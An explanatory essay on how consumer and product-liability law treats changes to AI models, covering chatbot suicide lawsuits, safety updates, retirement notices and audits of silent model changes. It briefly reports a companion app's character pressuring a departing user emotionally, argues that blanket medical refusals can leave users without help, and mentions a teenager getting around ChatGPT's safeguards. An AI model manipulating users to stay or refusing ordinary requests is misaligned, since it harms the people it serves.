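Families have sued chatbot companies over deaths since at least October 2024, when Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to fictional characters. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had killed himself after months of conversations with one of the characters. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about ideas expressed in the conversations. American courts may therefore make much the same distinction as the court in *Krone*.

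Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders, agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families. The companies admitted nothing, and because they settled, no jury will decide whether the design caused the death of Garcia's son.

The parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025. He was 16 and had talked to ChatGPT extensively before he killed himself. In an amended complaint, they alleged that OpenAI had twice loosened its rules on conversations about suicide in the year before he died, partly to keep people using the product. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that ChatGPT had directed him to help more than 100 times and that he had got around its safeguards.

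The allegation about the rules is particularly relevant to deployed models because the alleged wrong was a change that made the service less restrictive, which some users would have welcomed. His parents also asked the court to order specific changes, including adding parental controls and automatically ending conversations about suicide methods.

More families have since sued OpenAI, and Florida uses Raine's death in its own case (ABA Journal, *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*). No jury appears to have reached a verdict over a death linked to ChatGPT. The closest precedent is a Californian verdict against Meta and Google over social media (Kumar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026, *AI and Consumer Rights in India*). The jury found that the companies had built addictive platforms that harmed the mental health of a woman who had used them as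 a child. The plaintiff blamed features such as autoplay and recommendations, so her case did not have to rely on what any particular post said. Families suing chatbot companies can try the same approach, but they still have to prove that the design contributed to a death that may have had many causes.

### Character.AI stops open-ended chat for minors

On 29 October 2025, while Garcia's case was pending, Character.AI announced that people under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. Until then it limited them to two hours a day, a limit it planned to lower gradually. The company mentioned questions from regulators and news reports about how teenagers were using the service. It didn't say the lawsuits had forced the decision, but they were clearly part of the pressure.

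Teenagers could still make videos and stories with the characters, but they could no longer chat with them. This removed most of the value of a paid plan, which cost about $10 a month and offered things like faster replies and better memory. Teenagers who had prepaid for a year stood to lose the most, unless the company refunded them. Adults were less affected, though any whom the company's age checks mistook for minors had to prove otherwise.

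The company gave 27 days' notice and explained what would happen, so a deception claim based on the change itself would be weak. In the EU, a teenage subscriber would probably have had the right to cancel and get a refund for the unused period. In most American states, minors can back out of many contracts, which could help them recover money without proving wrongdoing.

Character.AI could have kept teenagers' chats and tried to make them safer. A ban affects many teenagers who were using the service harmlessly, but it is much easier to explain to a judge than a classifier that catches 95% of dangerous conversations. Lawsuits over rare, terrible outcomes may therefore push companies towards broader restrictions than a comparison of benefits and harms would support.

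### When an order changes or deletes the model

A court order or settlement can dictate changes directly. One example is the FTC's 2021 settlement with Everalbum, which made a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that the company had misled some users about when it applied facial recognition to their photos, had used photos to develop the technology, and had broken a promise to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts.

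The order required Everalbum to delete those photos and the models and algorithms it had developed using people's photos or the facial data extracted from them. Deleting only the photos would have let the company keep much of what it had gained. Like Gateway, Everalbum settled, so no court tested the remedy.

This remedy would be far more disruptive for a major chatbot. Ever's customers could still store photos without the facial recognition models, but deleting a chatbot's main model would take the product away from everyone who pays for it. Engineers also can't easily remove one group's data from a trained model, so the company might have to retrain it from scratch. An agency worried about safety would more likely demand testing, warnings or a new safeguard.

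Even a sensible safeguard can become a problem if an order specifies it too precisely. Suppose OpenAI settled a lawsuit by promising to end every conversation in which someone asks about suicide methods. If later research found that staying in the conversation and connecting the person to a counsellor saved more lives, OpenAI would need permission to switch to that approach. An order that instead required OpenAI to reduce dangerous answers, and to test whether it had done so, would let the company change its methods as the evidence changed.

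Consumer law isn't the only source of such orders, as the June 2026 export order affecting Claude Fable 5 showed.

### One medical update under both duties

The provider whose model gives dangerous dosage advice has a duty to fix it, but it also owes its European subscribers the service they paid for. Its main options compare as follows.

| What the provider does | If someone is injured | What it owes subscribers |
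|---|---|---|
| Leaves the fault in place | Possible compensation, with a missing update as the defect | Possibly a repair, if the advice falls below the normal standard |
| Fixes only the dangerous answers | Little risk from this fault | Notice of the update |
| Blocks every medical question | Little risk from this fault, but a possible claim if the block itself causes an injury | Probably notice and a right to leave |
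| Withdraws the model | No new injuries from the model | Refunds for those who leave, if the replacement is significantly worse |

The narrow fix is best if it works. If it will take two months to build, the provider should probably block all medical questions in the meantime. If 5,000 people who mostly used the model for medical questions then left, each with a €120 refund like the Berlin subscriber's, the provider would owe €600,000. One person who needs lifelong care after an overdose could cost the provider more.

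The two duties usually require different actions, so the provider can satisfy both by blocking the questions and paying the refunds. They would conflict only if a court ordered the provider to restore the unsafe model, which is unlikely.

But the broad block could also breach both duties. A mother whose child has swallowed some tablets might ask the model what to do and get a refusal with no emergency number. The model is then worse than the one she paid for, and if the refusal delays treatment, the child may have a claim that the update made the model defective. The provider could reduce both risks by referring users who ask blocked medical questions to emergency services or a poison centre, which is much quicker to build than a model that always gets the dose right.

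## Court and agency decisions on other products changed after sale

A provider that blocks medical questions to prevent injuries still has to deal with subscribers who feel they have lost something they paid for. Courts haven't yet decided such a dispute over an AI model, but judges and agencies have dealt with sellers that raised a fixed fee, switched off a home device, removed a feature from a games console and slowed down phones. The console maker and the phone maker both said their changes were protective.

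### Orkin raises a fixed fee

In 1966, Orkin, a pest-control company, began selling termite guarantees that lasted for the "lifetime" of a building. Customers kept the guarantee going by paying an annual fee, which the contract stated in dollars, such as $18 in one contract from 1966. The contracts let Orkin raise the fee only if someone altered the building's structure, and a 1968 pamphlet promised that the fee "never increases".

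In August 1980 Orkin began telling about 207,000 of these customers that their fees would rise by 40% or to $25, whichever was greater. In a memo, its president had listed only one advantage, about $2.3 million in extra income. The disadvantages he listed included lawsuits and the risk that long-serving employees would feel the company was going back on its word. By 1984 the increases had brought in about $7.5 million, or roughly $50 for each customer whose fee had gone up.

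In its 1986 decision *In the Matter of Orkin Exterminating Company, Inc*, the FTC ordered Orkin to restore the old fees and notify every affected customer. Orkin argued on appeal that the FTC had no power over a mere breach of contract that deceived nobody. The Eleventh Circuit Court of Appeals rejected this argument in *Orkin Exterminating Company, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1988), holding that breaking more than 200,000 contracts can be an unfair practice even without deception.

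The injury was substantial because so many households had each paid a little more. The FTC had found no offsetting benefit, since customers got the same service as before, and Orkin didn't contest that finding on appeal. Customers could not reasonably have avoided the increase, because the contract contained no warning of it and Orkin produced no evidence that a competitor would have offered them a fee fixed for life.

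Orkin restored the old fee for about 21,500 people, but it told customers about this option only if they complained. The Eleventh Circuit agreed with the FTC that this gave the others no real chance to limit their losses. An AI provider would have the same problem if it refunded subscribers who complained without telling the others that refunds were available.

The court also disregarded Orkin's claim that it had relied in good faith on its lawyers, because the unfairness test depends on injury to consumers, not the seller's state of mind. A provider therefore can't defend a safety update just by showing that it meant well. It has to show that the update has benefits, which Orkin's fee increase lacked.

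The closest AI equivalent to Orkin's fee increase would be a provider cutting the guaranteed number of messages in a prepaid annual plan partway through the year to save money. Adding a safety classifier is less similar, because providers don't usually promise to answer every request. Unlike Orkin's contracts, most AI contracts also reserve the provider's right to make changes.

The remedy is harder to apply to AI models because restoring an old model might endanger people, which restoring an $18 fee does not. The remedy was also limited. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Orkin Trapped Its Customers, Judge Rules; Fee Hike Voided*, the FTC judge who first heard the case ordered no refunds, though an agency spokesman said the full commission could seek them later.

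### Nest switches off the Revolv hub

Revolv sold a $299 hub that controlled lights, locks and thermostats through an app and an online service. The hub came with a "lifetime subscription", according to perzanow.ski's *FTC's Revolv investigation*. Nest, a maker of smart thermostats, bought Revolv in October 2014 and stopped selling the hub. In February 2016, Nest announced that the hubs people already owned would stop working on 15 May.

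Nest at first said it would consider complaints case by case. After bad publicity, it offered everyone a full refund.

In a letter closing their investigation that July, FTC staff wrote that reasonable consumers would not expect the company to make their hubs unusable. Staff were concerned that disabling the hubs would cause substantial injury that buyers couldn't reasonably avoid, and they cited Orkin. They did not treat the expiration of Revolv's one-year warranty as decisive.

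Agency staff closed the case partly because Revolv had sold few hubs and partly because Nest was refunding the purchase price and had announced the refunds on its website, in the app and by email. The letter isn't a ruling, and staff said that closing the case did not mean Nest had obeyed the law. But the letter is good evidence that refunds matter to the agency. Nest had also given more than two months' notice of the shutdown, but staff did not list this among their reasons.

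A provider with millions of subscribers couldn't argue that few customers were affected, so it would have to rely more on refunds. These would cost less per customer than Nest's did. Nest returned the full price of a device that some people had used for two years, because the device was now worthless. A chatbot provider would refund the unused part of the subscription.

### Sony removes a feature for security

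Sony launched the PlayStation 3 in 2006 with a feature called "Other OS" that let owners install Linux, a free operating system, and use the console as a personal computer. Sony dropped the feature from a new model in 2009 but assured existing owners that they would keep it. In April 2010 it released an update that disabled the feature on their consoles too.

Owners who refused the update lost access to Sony's online gaming network and to any future games and films that required the update. Sony's stated purpose was to improve security or protect intellectual property. The owners who sued alleged that Sony really wanted to save money.

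Judge Richard Seeborg of the Northern District of California dismissed *In re Sony PS3 "Other OS" Litigation* in 2011. He distinguished the console, which people owned, from the network, which Sony ran. The owners had not shown that Sony had to keep the network running for any particular period, so Sony could set conditions for using it. Their lawyers had compared Sony to a carmaker that disabled the batteries in its customers' hybrids. Seeborg thought Sony was more like a carmaker that ran an amusement park for its customers' cars and began admitting hybrids only if the owners let it disable the batteries.

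The owners appealed, and the Ninth Circuit revived part of their case in *In re Sony PS3 "Other OS" Litigation* (2014). Their warranty claims still failed, because Sony had said that the console would last ten years but not that this feature would, and its terms warned that updates "may cause some loss of functionality".

That warning did not defeat the claims about advertising. The appeals court accepted that Sony's statements at the time of sale could have misled buyers because Sony later made them choose between two advertised features. The owners said they had read those statements and paid more for the console because of them, and the court treated the extra money as their loss.

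This reasoning could help subscribers who signed up while a provider was truthfully advertising that its model "never blocks legitimate security research". It suggests that a later change can expose the provider to a claim over the earlier advertisement, even if the provider wasn't planning the change when it ran the advertisement. The Ninth Circuit required more for intentional fraud, and dismissed that claim because the owners alleged only that Sony knew it could remove the feature, not that it intended to. The decision is weak authority, though, because it isn't binding precedent and the judges were deciding only whether the allegations, if true, would be enough.

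For the same reason, the court did not evaluate Sony's security argument. The owners alleged that the update's benefits did not outweigh their loss, and at that stage the judges had to assume this was true. The parties settled before the allegation could be tested at trial.

The buyers' first settlement with Sony offered $55 to people who could prove they had installed Linux and $9 to other eligible buyers, according to Truth in Advertising's *PlayStation 3*. A judge refused to give it final approval in January 2017. A judge later approved a settlement that created a $3.75 million fund, of which $1.25 million went to lawyers' fees and costs, according to the Northern District of California's *In re Sony PS3 "Other OS" Litigation* (2018). Sony admitted no wrongdoing and did not have to restore the feature.

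The case took eight years, about as long as Orkin's customers waited between the first fee increase and the appeal ruling. An AI company might replace its main model a dozen times in that period. A subscriber who won would probably get money rather than the old model, because by then there would be little point in bringing it back.

### Apple and HP say too little

In January 2017 Apple released an iPhone update to stop older phones from switching off unexpectedly. An ageing battery can't always supply enough power when the processor is working hard, so the update reduced the processor's maximum speed. Apple told people that the update prevented shutdowns, but not that it slowed their phones.

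The slowdown became widely known in December 2017, after a software developer published speed tests of phones running different versions of Apple's operating system. Apple confirmed the slowdown, apologised and cut the price of a replacement battery from $79 to $29. A few months later it added a setting that showed the battery's condition and let owners turn the slowdown off.

France's consumer protection authority fined Apple €25 million in February 2020 for failing to tell iPhone owners that updates could slow their phones. Owners of slowed phones might have spent hundreds of dollars on new ones, not knowing that a new battery would fix the problem. In the United States, Apple agreed to pay between $310 million and $500 million to settle a class action, and people who claimed received about $92 each. It paid another $113 million to settle with more than 30 states and promised to give clearer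 information about how it managed battery power. Apple denied wrongdoing in the American cases.

Apple paid much more than Sony, although its protective reason was easier to believe. A phone that slows down is better than one that dies during an emergency call, and Apple could have said so in the update notes. It would have lost nothing, because nobody could have used the information to defeat the protection. AI providers can be just as open about most safety updates.

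The same applies to reasoning time. If a provider secretly reduces it, for safety or any other reason, a subscriber may conclude that she needs the more expensive plan. Her loss would then be the price of an upgrade she didn't need, which is easier to prove than the harm from slightly worse answers.

However, Apple's "off" setting would not suit many safety updates to AI models. Unexpected shutdowns mainly affected the phone's owner, so Apple could let owners choose between a slower phone and the risk of shutdowns. A provider can't let users turn off a classifier that protects other people.

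In September 2016, the firmware built into many HP printers, which is the software that runs them, began to reject other companies' ink cartridges that had worked the day before. HP said the feature protected customers from counterfeit cartridges and protected its own intellectual property, but it also protected HP's ink sales. After complaints, HP apologised for communicating badly and released optional firmware that removed the block.

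Customers sued HP in California, and a federal judge let several of their claims proceed. HP settled for $1.5 million and agreed not to put the feature back on the affected printers, without admitting wrongdoing. This remedy worked because the old firmware was harmless. The same remedy would be bad for a safety classifier, but reasonable if a provider had used "safety" as an excuse to block a competitor's tools.

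### German courts disagree about Prime Video

Amazon Prime costs €8.99 a month or €89.90 a year in Germany and includes free delivery, music and the streaming service Prime Video. On 3 January 2024 Amazon emailed subscribers that films and series would contain a limited amount of advertising from 5 February. It told them that they didn't need to do anything and that the price would stay the same. Subscribers could avoid the advertisements by paying another €2.99 a month. Those who didn't pay also lost the best picture and sound quality and a feature for watching films together from different places.

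Germany's federation of consumer associations sued over the email and won in a Munich regional court (LG München I, *Irreführung durch unwahre Angaben bei Änderung des Angebots beim Umfang der Werbeausstrahlung*, 2025). The court held that films without advertising breaks were part of what subscribers had bought, so Amazon needed their consent to add breaks. It found the email misleading because it implied that Amazon could make the change without that consent. The court ordered Amazon to send the affected subscribers a correction once the judgment became final.

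The judges relied partly on Amazon's own announcement, in which the company repeatedly called the new advertising a "change". By charging customers €2.99 to avoid the ads, Amazon had also valued the change at about a third of the monthly price. An AI provider that moved a popular model to a more expensive plan would create similar evidence against itself.

Bavaria's highest state court, the BayObLG, took the opposite view on 17 July 2026 (*Erfolglose Klage einer Verbraucherzentrale gegen Streaming-Inhalte mit neuen Werbeformaten und Qualitätseinbußen*, 2026). A regional consumer association had brought a collective action, for which 180,306 people had registered by January 2026. It wanted Amazon to repay the €2.99 to those who had paid it, and at least half the subscription fee to those who hadn't. Awarding everyone €2.99 a month up to the hearing in May 2026 would have cost Amazon about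 €80 per person, or roughly €14.5 million in total.

The court dismissed the action because Amazon had never promised that Prime Video would be free of advertising. The terms didn't mention advertising on Prime Video, although Amazon expressly promised music without advertisements as part of the same subscription. The association produced two old advertisements, but one was an American announcement from 2011 and the other concerned films that customers bought or rented separately. An advertisement from 2018 said that Prime Video contained limited advertising.

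The BayObLG also rejected the argument that years of uninterrupted films had given subscribers a right to more of them. Under that argument, anything a company did for long enough would become a legal duty. The court found no promise to keep a particular picture quality or the shared viewing feature, and it thought the email had truthfully told subscribers what was about to happen.

If the Bavarian court is right, a subscriber who has received frank answers from a model for two years can't claim a right to them unless the contract or the advertising promised them. This would give providers a lot of freedom both to make safety updates and to cut costs. The Munich judgment gives subscribers more protection, but it could discourage honest announcements. A provider might describe a new classifier as "ongoing improvements" to avoid having the word "change" quoted against it. On this point, the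 Bavarian court's holding that a later email can't determine what the contract required seems better.

The LG München I also held that the German version of Article 19, the EU rule on changing digital services, didn't apply to Prime Video because that rule covers only products supplied continuously. This is hard to understand, since a streaming subscription seems to be supplied continuously. If other courts agreed, the Berlin subscriber who lost her model would lose her right to leave within 30 days, and her provider would lose Article 19's permission to make changes.

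Part of the Bavarian judgment would help subscribers in a stronger case. Amazon argued that subscribers' losses couldn't be the same because some never watched Prime Video. The court disagreed, because everyone had paid for the same opportunity to use it. It suggested that €2.99 a month could be a measure of the loss if there had been one. A consumer association suing over a changed model might therefore not have to examine how each subscriber used it. But the court found the claims of people who had bought the extra option inadmissible as a group, because each might have bought it for a different reason.

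The Munich judgment was still not final in July 2026. Collective judgments like the Bavarian one can go to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, so that court may have to choose between the two approaches.

Subscribers did better when Amazon raised the price of Prime, which their contracts clearly fixed. Amazon relied on a clause in its terms, but heise online's *Invalid price increase* reported that an appeal court in Düsseldorf held the clause invalid because it let Amazon change prices without transparent criteria. Amazon needed each customer's express consent, although it could have cancelled the old subscriptions and offered new ones at the higher price.

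### The Crew and the length of support

The French company Ubisoft released the racing game The Crew in 2014. Players had to be connected to Ubisoft's servers even when they played alone. Ubisoft stopped selling the game in December 2023 and closed the servers on 31 March 2024, after which nobody could play it. The company offered refunds only to recent buyers.

Two players sued in California in November 2024, alleging that Ubisoft had led them to think they were buying a game when they were only renting access to it. Ubisoft replied that it had warned buyers on the packaging that it could end online features with 30 days' notice. The dispute resembles the one about Revolv, except that most of Ubisoft's customers got no refund and had used the product for much longer.

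The closure also inspired a European citizens' initiative called "Stop Destroying Videogames", which collected about 1.3 million valid signatures. Its organisers want publishers to leave games in a playable state, for example by letting players run their own servers. They aren't asking publishers to run servers forever. A successful initiative obliges the European Commission to reply and give reasons, but not to propose a law.

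A rule that makes sense for a racing game could be dangerous if applied to a powerful AI model. For a model, the equivalent of a private server would be a copy of its weights. Releasing a retired model's weights would please people attached to it, but anyone could then remove its safeguards, and the provider couldn't fix a danger it discovered later.

A more modest solution is to tell buyers how long support will last. In November 2024 FTC staff published a survey of 184 internet-connected products, such as hearing aids, security cameras and door locks. The product pages for only 21, about 11%, showed how long the manufacturer would provide software updates. Staff warned that a manufacturer could deceive buyers if it implied that a product would work for longer than it planned to support it. Staff also thought that leaving out this information could break federal warranty law if the product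 had a written warranty.

A support period could work for AI models if it allowed for emergencies. A provider could promise to keep a model available until a certain date unless it had to withdraw the model to prevent serious harm, in which case it would refund subscribers for the remaining time. Subscribers could then plan their work, and the provider could withdraw a dangerous model without breaking its promise.

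### An owned device and a monthly service

These disputes all depended largely on what the seller had promised. Orkin had put a fee in its contracts and Sony had advertised a feature, while the Bavarian court found that Amazon had promised nothing about advertising in its films. A general warning that the product might change helped Sony against the warranty claims but not against the claims about its advertisements. AI providers should expect similar treatment if their sales pages name a model and their terms say that anything may change.

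The financial comparison is less exact. A Revolv hub buyer had paid in advance for years of use, which makes her more like an annual chatbot subscriber than a monthly one. Suppose a subscriber prepays for a year, at $50 a month, for a plan that includes a particular model, when the plan without it costs $20 a month. If the provider withdraws the model after four months, then under the theory the Ninth Circuit accepted in Sony's case, she lost the extra $30 for each of the remaining eight months, or $240.

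A chatbot subscriber also has less control than most device owners. A PlayStation owner could refuse Sony's update and go on using Linux, but a subscriber can't refuse a change made on the provider's computers. Seeborg's reasoning can support either side. The lack of a choice makes the change look more unilateral, but the subscriber is using something much like Sony's network, which Seeborg thought Sony had no duty to keep running. The Ninth Circuit seemed to give the choice less weight, because refusing the update also meant losing something people had paid for.

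Notice and refunds seem to matter more than good motives. Sony and Amazon announced their changes but still spent years defending themselves in court because they offered no refunds. Nest had no protective reason for its change, but it offered full refunds and the FTC closed its investigation. Apple had a good reason for its change but paid hundreds of millions of dollars because it hadn't explained it.

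None of these sellers combined a protective change with an honest announcement and refunds for people who wanted to leave. Such a case would best show how consumer law treats a careful safety update, but customers would have much less to sue about, which may be why the courts have not had to decide one.

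## Contract terms, retirement notices and tests for silent changes

In the disputes over consoles, phones and films, customers did best when they could quote a promise and show that the seller had broken it. AI companies promise little in their consumer contracts. A subscriber who suspects a silent change may also have to prove it from the model's answers, which vary even when nothing has changed.

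### What providers reserve

OpenAI and Anthropic offer the terms below to consumers outside Europe. Anthropic's terms are from October 2025, but ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Consumer Terms* (2026), a page that tracks contract changes, still showed the same version on 21 October 2026.

| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the service | No notice promised | Allowed "at any time without notice to you" |
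| Changes to the terms | 30 days' notice if they materially harm the customer | Using the service after the change counts as agreement |
| Price increases | 30 days' notice, starting at the next renewal | The same |
| Ending a service or subscription | Advance notice and a refund of unused prepayments | An effort to give notice of ending a service; a refund for the unused period if Anthropic ends a subscription bought on its website, except after a breach |
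| Maximum liability | 12 months' payments or $100, whichever is more | Six months' payments or $100, whichever is more |
| Disputes | Individual arbitration unless the customer opts out, or a small claims court | Courts in San Francisco |

Both companies promise more notice of a higher price than of a worse service. Raising a $20 subscription to $25 requires at least 30 days' notice. Cutting the usage allowance by a fifth raises the price of each answer by as much, but either contract would let the company do it immediately.

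The refund clauses apply when the provider ends a service or a subscription, and retiring a model usually does neither. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, subscribers could still use ChatGPT, so OpenAI's clause probably didn't entitle them to a refund. Anthropic's clause also doesn't clearly cover subscribers whom the company cuts off to comply with the law.

The liability limits would rarely reduce a refund. After a year at $20 a month, a subscriber could claim up to $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic. Anthropic counts only the previous six months' payments, so someone who prepaid for a year in January and had a problem in September could claim no more than $100. The limits would matter more to a freelance programmer who lost a $3,000 contract because her model got worse. Both companies also exclude indirect losses like this one, as far as the law allows.

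OpenAI's arbitration rules would make it hard to get a single ruling on whether a model was silently changed. If at least 25 customers with the same lawyers file similar claims within 90 days, the arbitration company groups the claims into batches of up to 50. Five thousand claims about the same silent change would need 100 batches, each with its own arbitrator, and the arbitrators might disagree about whether the model had changed. Anthropic has no arbitration clause, which makes a class action easier.

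Google (2024) promised more notice in its terms for customers outside the EU. It said it would give "reasonable advance notice" of material changes that harm people's use of a service, except in urgent situations such as preventing abuse. When it updated its terms in 2026, it told users who disagreed with the new version to stop using its services (Google, *Learn more about our updated Terms of Service*, 2026).

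For European customers, Google follows Article 19 of the Digital Content Directive closely. It promises to change services only for valid reasons, to describe harmful changes by email, and to let customers leave if the harm is more than minor. It also makes an exception for emergencies, which may not bind consumers because Article 19 contains no such exception.

OpenAI and Anthropic also have separate terms for European customers. According to OpenAI's *Terms of Use Updates*, the company promises these customers reasonable skill and care and acknowledges that consumers in the European Economic Area have a legal guarantee.

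If an update "materially reduces" what the service can do, OpenAI must email the business customer, who then has five business days to decide to leave. OpenAI's consumers outside Europe don't have this right. Five business days isn't long to test a changed model, especially if the customer has built a product on it.

### Two studies of the terms

*Terms of (Ab)Use* shows how common such clauses are. Its researchers read the terms of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek and Mistral's Le Chat, as archived in November 2025, from the position of an EU consumer. Two people answered 59 questions about each service, such as whether its contract described specific features or guaranteed any level of quality. They gave different answers in 29 cases, and in another 57 only one of them recorded an answer. An experienced adjudicator then resolved these cases with them. The trained readers' answers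 did not match in roughly a quarter of all cases, so ordinary subscribers have little chance of knowing what they agreed to.

None of the six providers described specific features in its terms. All six provided for 30 days' notice of changes to the terms, but none did so for changes to the service itself. The researchers found that these clauses matched an entry in the EU's list of potentially unfair terms, the one on altering a product without a valid reason.

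They also cite an argument that changing a service effectively changes its terms. If a court accepted this, it could require 30 days' notice before a change that makes a model worse. The court would then need to make an exception for urgent safety updates, because OpenAI's promise of notice doesn't include one.

The study's yes-or-no coding hides some differences. Gemini gets the same mark as Claude for changes without notice, although Google promises to announce harmful changes. The study also calls the clauses only "potentially" unfair, and no court has ruled on them.

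Companion apps, which people use for simulated friendship or romance, can give even less warning. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort et al., 2026) examined five popular ones. Four of them, Nomi, HiWaifu, Paradot and Linky, apply new terms immediately and without notice. The paper also found it unclear what a subscription to Nomi or Replika includes. This makes it harder for a subscriber to show that a later change took something away.

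These apps may make it harder for customers who dislike new terms to leave. When a tester said they planned to unsubscribe and delete Nomi, its character replied, "I value our friendship and would miss you deeply." This is one message, and the researchers did not systematically test how often such messages appear. But a regulator deciding whether customers could reasonably have avoided an injury by leaving should consider them.

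### The same audit a year later

Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, shows how little a customer can rely on a test of last year's model. The study asked AI models to decide whether to invest in a startup, and how much. Each model received the same pitch from founders who differed only in their university and their name, which signalled gender and origin. Each run presented 216 founder profiles to a model 25 times each, for 5,400 requests. Facchini ran the test in September 2025, in September 2026 and again five weeks later, for a total of 248,400 requests.

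By the second round, only one of the original four models was still available in the same way. Google and Mistral had retired theirs, and Together AI, a company that hosts other developers' models, had withdrawn DeepSeek-V3.1 from the service Facchini used. The remaining model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, had a dated version name, which normally means the model should stay the same.

GPT-4.1's answers still changed over a year. In 2025 it offered founders from Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua an average of €16,950 more than founders from less prestigious universities. A year later, with exactly the same prompts, the gap was €12,966, and a preference for French names over white American ones had disappeared. Differences this large across the nine effects measured would arise by chance about once in 200 times.

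The evidence for any single effect was weaker, and none of the nine changes was significant by itself under the study's strictest test, which allows for the small number of founder names. Facchini's 2025 data also don't record which model answered. It is fairly likely that something changed, but the study can't establish whether OpenAI altered the model, replaced it or only changed how it ran.

Every model favoured founders from elite universities, so replacing a model didn't remove the bias, though it could change its form. DeepSeek's older model was 7 percentage points more likely to fund these founders than other founders, and for its successor the gap was 33 points. Among founders who got money, the gap in the amount fell from €30,435 to €9,403. Someone who measured only the amounts would have concluded that the new model was fairer.

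An individual customer faces the same problem on a smaller scale. A novelist who tries a model for a week learns only how it writes that week. EU law lets her hold the provider to how the trial version wrote, but only if she can still show how it wrote.

### Retirement notices

Facchini also collected the notice periods that providers say they will give before retiring a model. These policies cover programmers who use the models directly, and app subscribers may get much less notice. For example, ChatGPT users got fifteen days' notice of GPT-4o's removal.

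| Provider | Stated notice | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months; three for specialised versions; about two weeks for previews | Three months for GPT-4.1 |
| Mistral | Six months; one for models not yet generally available | Three months for Mistral Large 2411 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Fable 5.1 still available, with no retirement before September 2027 |
| Together AI | Two to three weeks; three days for redirecting requests | DeepSeek-V3.1 withdrawn from the shared service in May 2026 |
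| Google | None for stable models; two weeks for previews | Three and a half months for Gemini 2.0 Flash |

OpenAI and Mistral each gave about three months' notice, half of what they had promised in their policies. Mistral announced on 27 February 2026 that it would retire its model on 31 May. OpenAI announced on 14 October that GPT-4.1 would shut down on 14 January 2027. Google had not promised any notice for a stable model but gave slightly more notice than either company.

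OpenAI's policy allows a shorter period for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason for the shorter notice on GPT-4.1. The exception is sensible, since nobody should have to keep a dangerous model running for six months. But if a provider can use it without saying so, customers can't tell a safety decision from a commercial one. The provider would only need to say "for safety reasons" in the announcement.

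A customer might argue that missing a published deadline is deceptive, much as the FTC argued when Gateway broke its promise to announce changes to its privacy policy. She would have to show that the six months mattered to her choice. A developer who needs five months to test a replacement could probably show this, but one who can switch models in an afternoon could not. A claim for breach of contract looks harder, because Facchini found no contract that guaranteed a particular model would stay stable or that changes to it would be announced. Anthropic's 60 days' notice, for instance, appears in its documentation but not in its commercial terms.

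A model's name can also stay in use after the model is replaced. On 8 October 2026, eight weeks after releasing Gemini 3.7 Flash, Google began sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google announced this rerouting in a changelog, but a programmer who read only the model's answers would have seen no sign of it.

### Keeping models after retirement

Some voluntary commitments go further than notice. Anthropic says it will preserve the weights of its models for as long as the company exists. It has also set an earliest retirement date for Fable 5.1, which comes close to the support period that FTC staff wanted for connected devices.

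Subscribers can't use a model that Anthropic has only stored, so preserving it doesn't replace a refund. But preservation would let Anthropic bring back a model it had retired too hastily, or give researchers controlled access to it.

Preserved weights could be useful in court too, because an expert could run the old and new models side by side. The provider would need to keep the old system prompt, safety classifiers and settings as well, since the weights alone don't reproduce the service that customers had. This archive would also help a provider show that a model hadn't changed when users thought it had.

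### How outsiders test for a change

Suppose a subscriber thinks her model has started refusing more of her requests. To check, she would need to:

1. Write a fixed set of prompts and save their exact wording.
2. Send them, and save the answers with the date, the settings and any version label.
3. Repeat the test soon afterwards to see how much the answers vary anyway.
4. Repeat it after the suspected change, and check whether the difference is larger than the ordinary variation.

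She has to start testing before the change, which is difficult if she doesn't know one is coming. She also needs about 420 prompts each time she tests to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in refusals from 1% to 4%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The subscriber in the earlier example, who lost 3% of her answers to a new safety classifier, made only 500 requests a month.

Testing for many changes at once creates more false alarms. If a tester checks nine unrelated behaviours and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm for each, the chance of at least one is 37%. Facchini corrected for this, which is partly why the evidence for each change in GPT-4.1 was weak.

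Facchini's third round shows why the repeat test matters. GPT-4.1's preference for elite universities barely moved in five weeks, so its change over the previous year stood out. With GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, the preference halved in five weeks, but it had swung by almost as much between the first and second halves of a single run. Facchini attributes the difference to instability. A tester who had taken one short sample on each date might have accused OpenAI of silently changing the model.

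Large differences between versions of a model are easy to misread. In an early study, published in 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and reported that it had become much worse at recognising prime numbers. Critics noticed that the first version of the test contained only primes, so a model that had switched from usually answering "prime" to usually answering "not prime" would fail it without having become worse at mathematics.

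Other tests compare the whole range of answers. The tester collects answers from the service and from a trusted copy of the model, and calculates how different the two sets are. She then shuffles the sets together and splits them at random many times, to see how often chance alone produces a difference that large. In 2024 Gao, Liang and Guestrin found that a test of this kind typically caught altered models 77% of the time with about ten answers per prompt. They applied it to 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that didn't match those from Meta's originals.

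This method works best for models like Llama, because anyone can download a copy to compare against. Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic has a trusted copy of ChatGPT's or Claude's models, so a tester has to compare new answers with ones she saved earlier. Cai and colleagues found in 2025 that it is hard to detect subtle changes, or the substitution of another model for only some requests, with tests based only on text. If a provider reroutes one request in twenty, 95 of every 100 answers still come from the right model.

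Version labels are much easier to check, but an unchanged label doesn't prove that the service is unchanged. Four of the six companies in Facchini's document review offer fixed version names. Only Anthropic promises without restriction that the model behind such a name will stay the same, and its promise doesn't cover routing, safety filters, default settings or the computers the model runs on. When Anthropic brought back Claude Fable 5 on 1 July 2026, for example, it kept the same weights but added a new safety filter. OpenAI says it changes its computing setup a few times a year, and that this can alter a model's answers.

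In Facchini's data, Fable 5.1's preference for elite universities grew by about a quarter in five weeks, although every answer carried the same version label. The change passed the strict statistical test, but with only one repeat, Facchini couldn't tell whether it was lasting or just noise.

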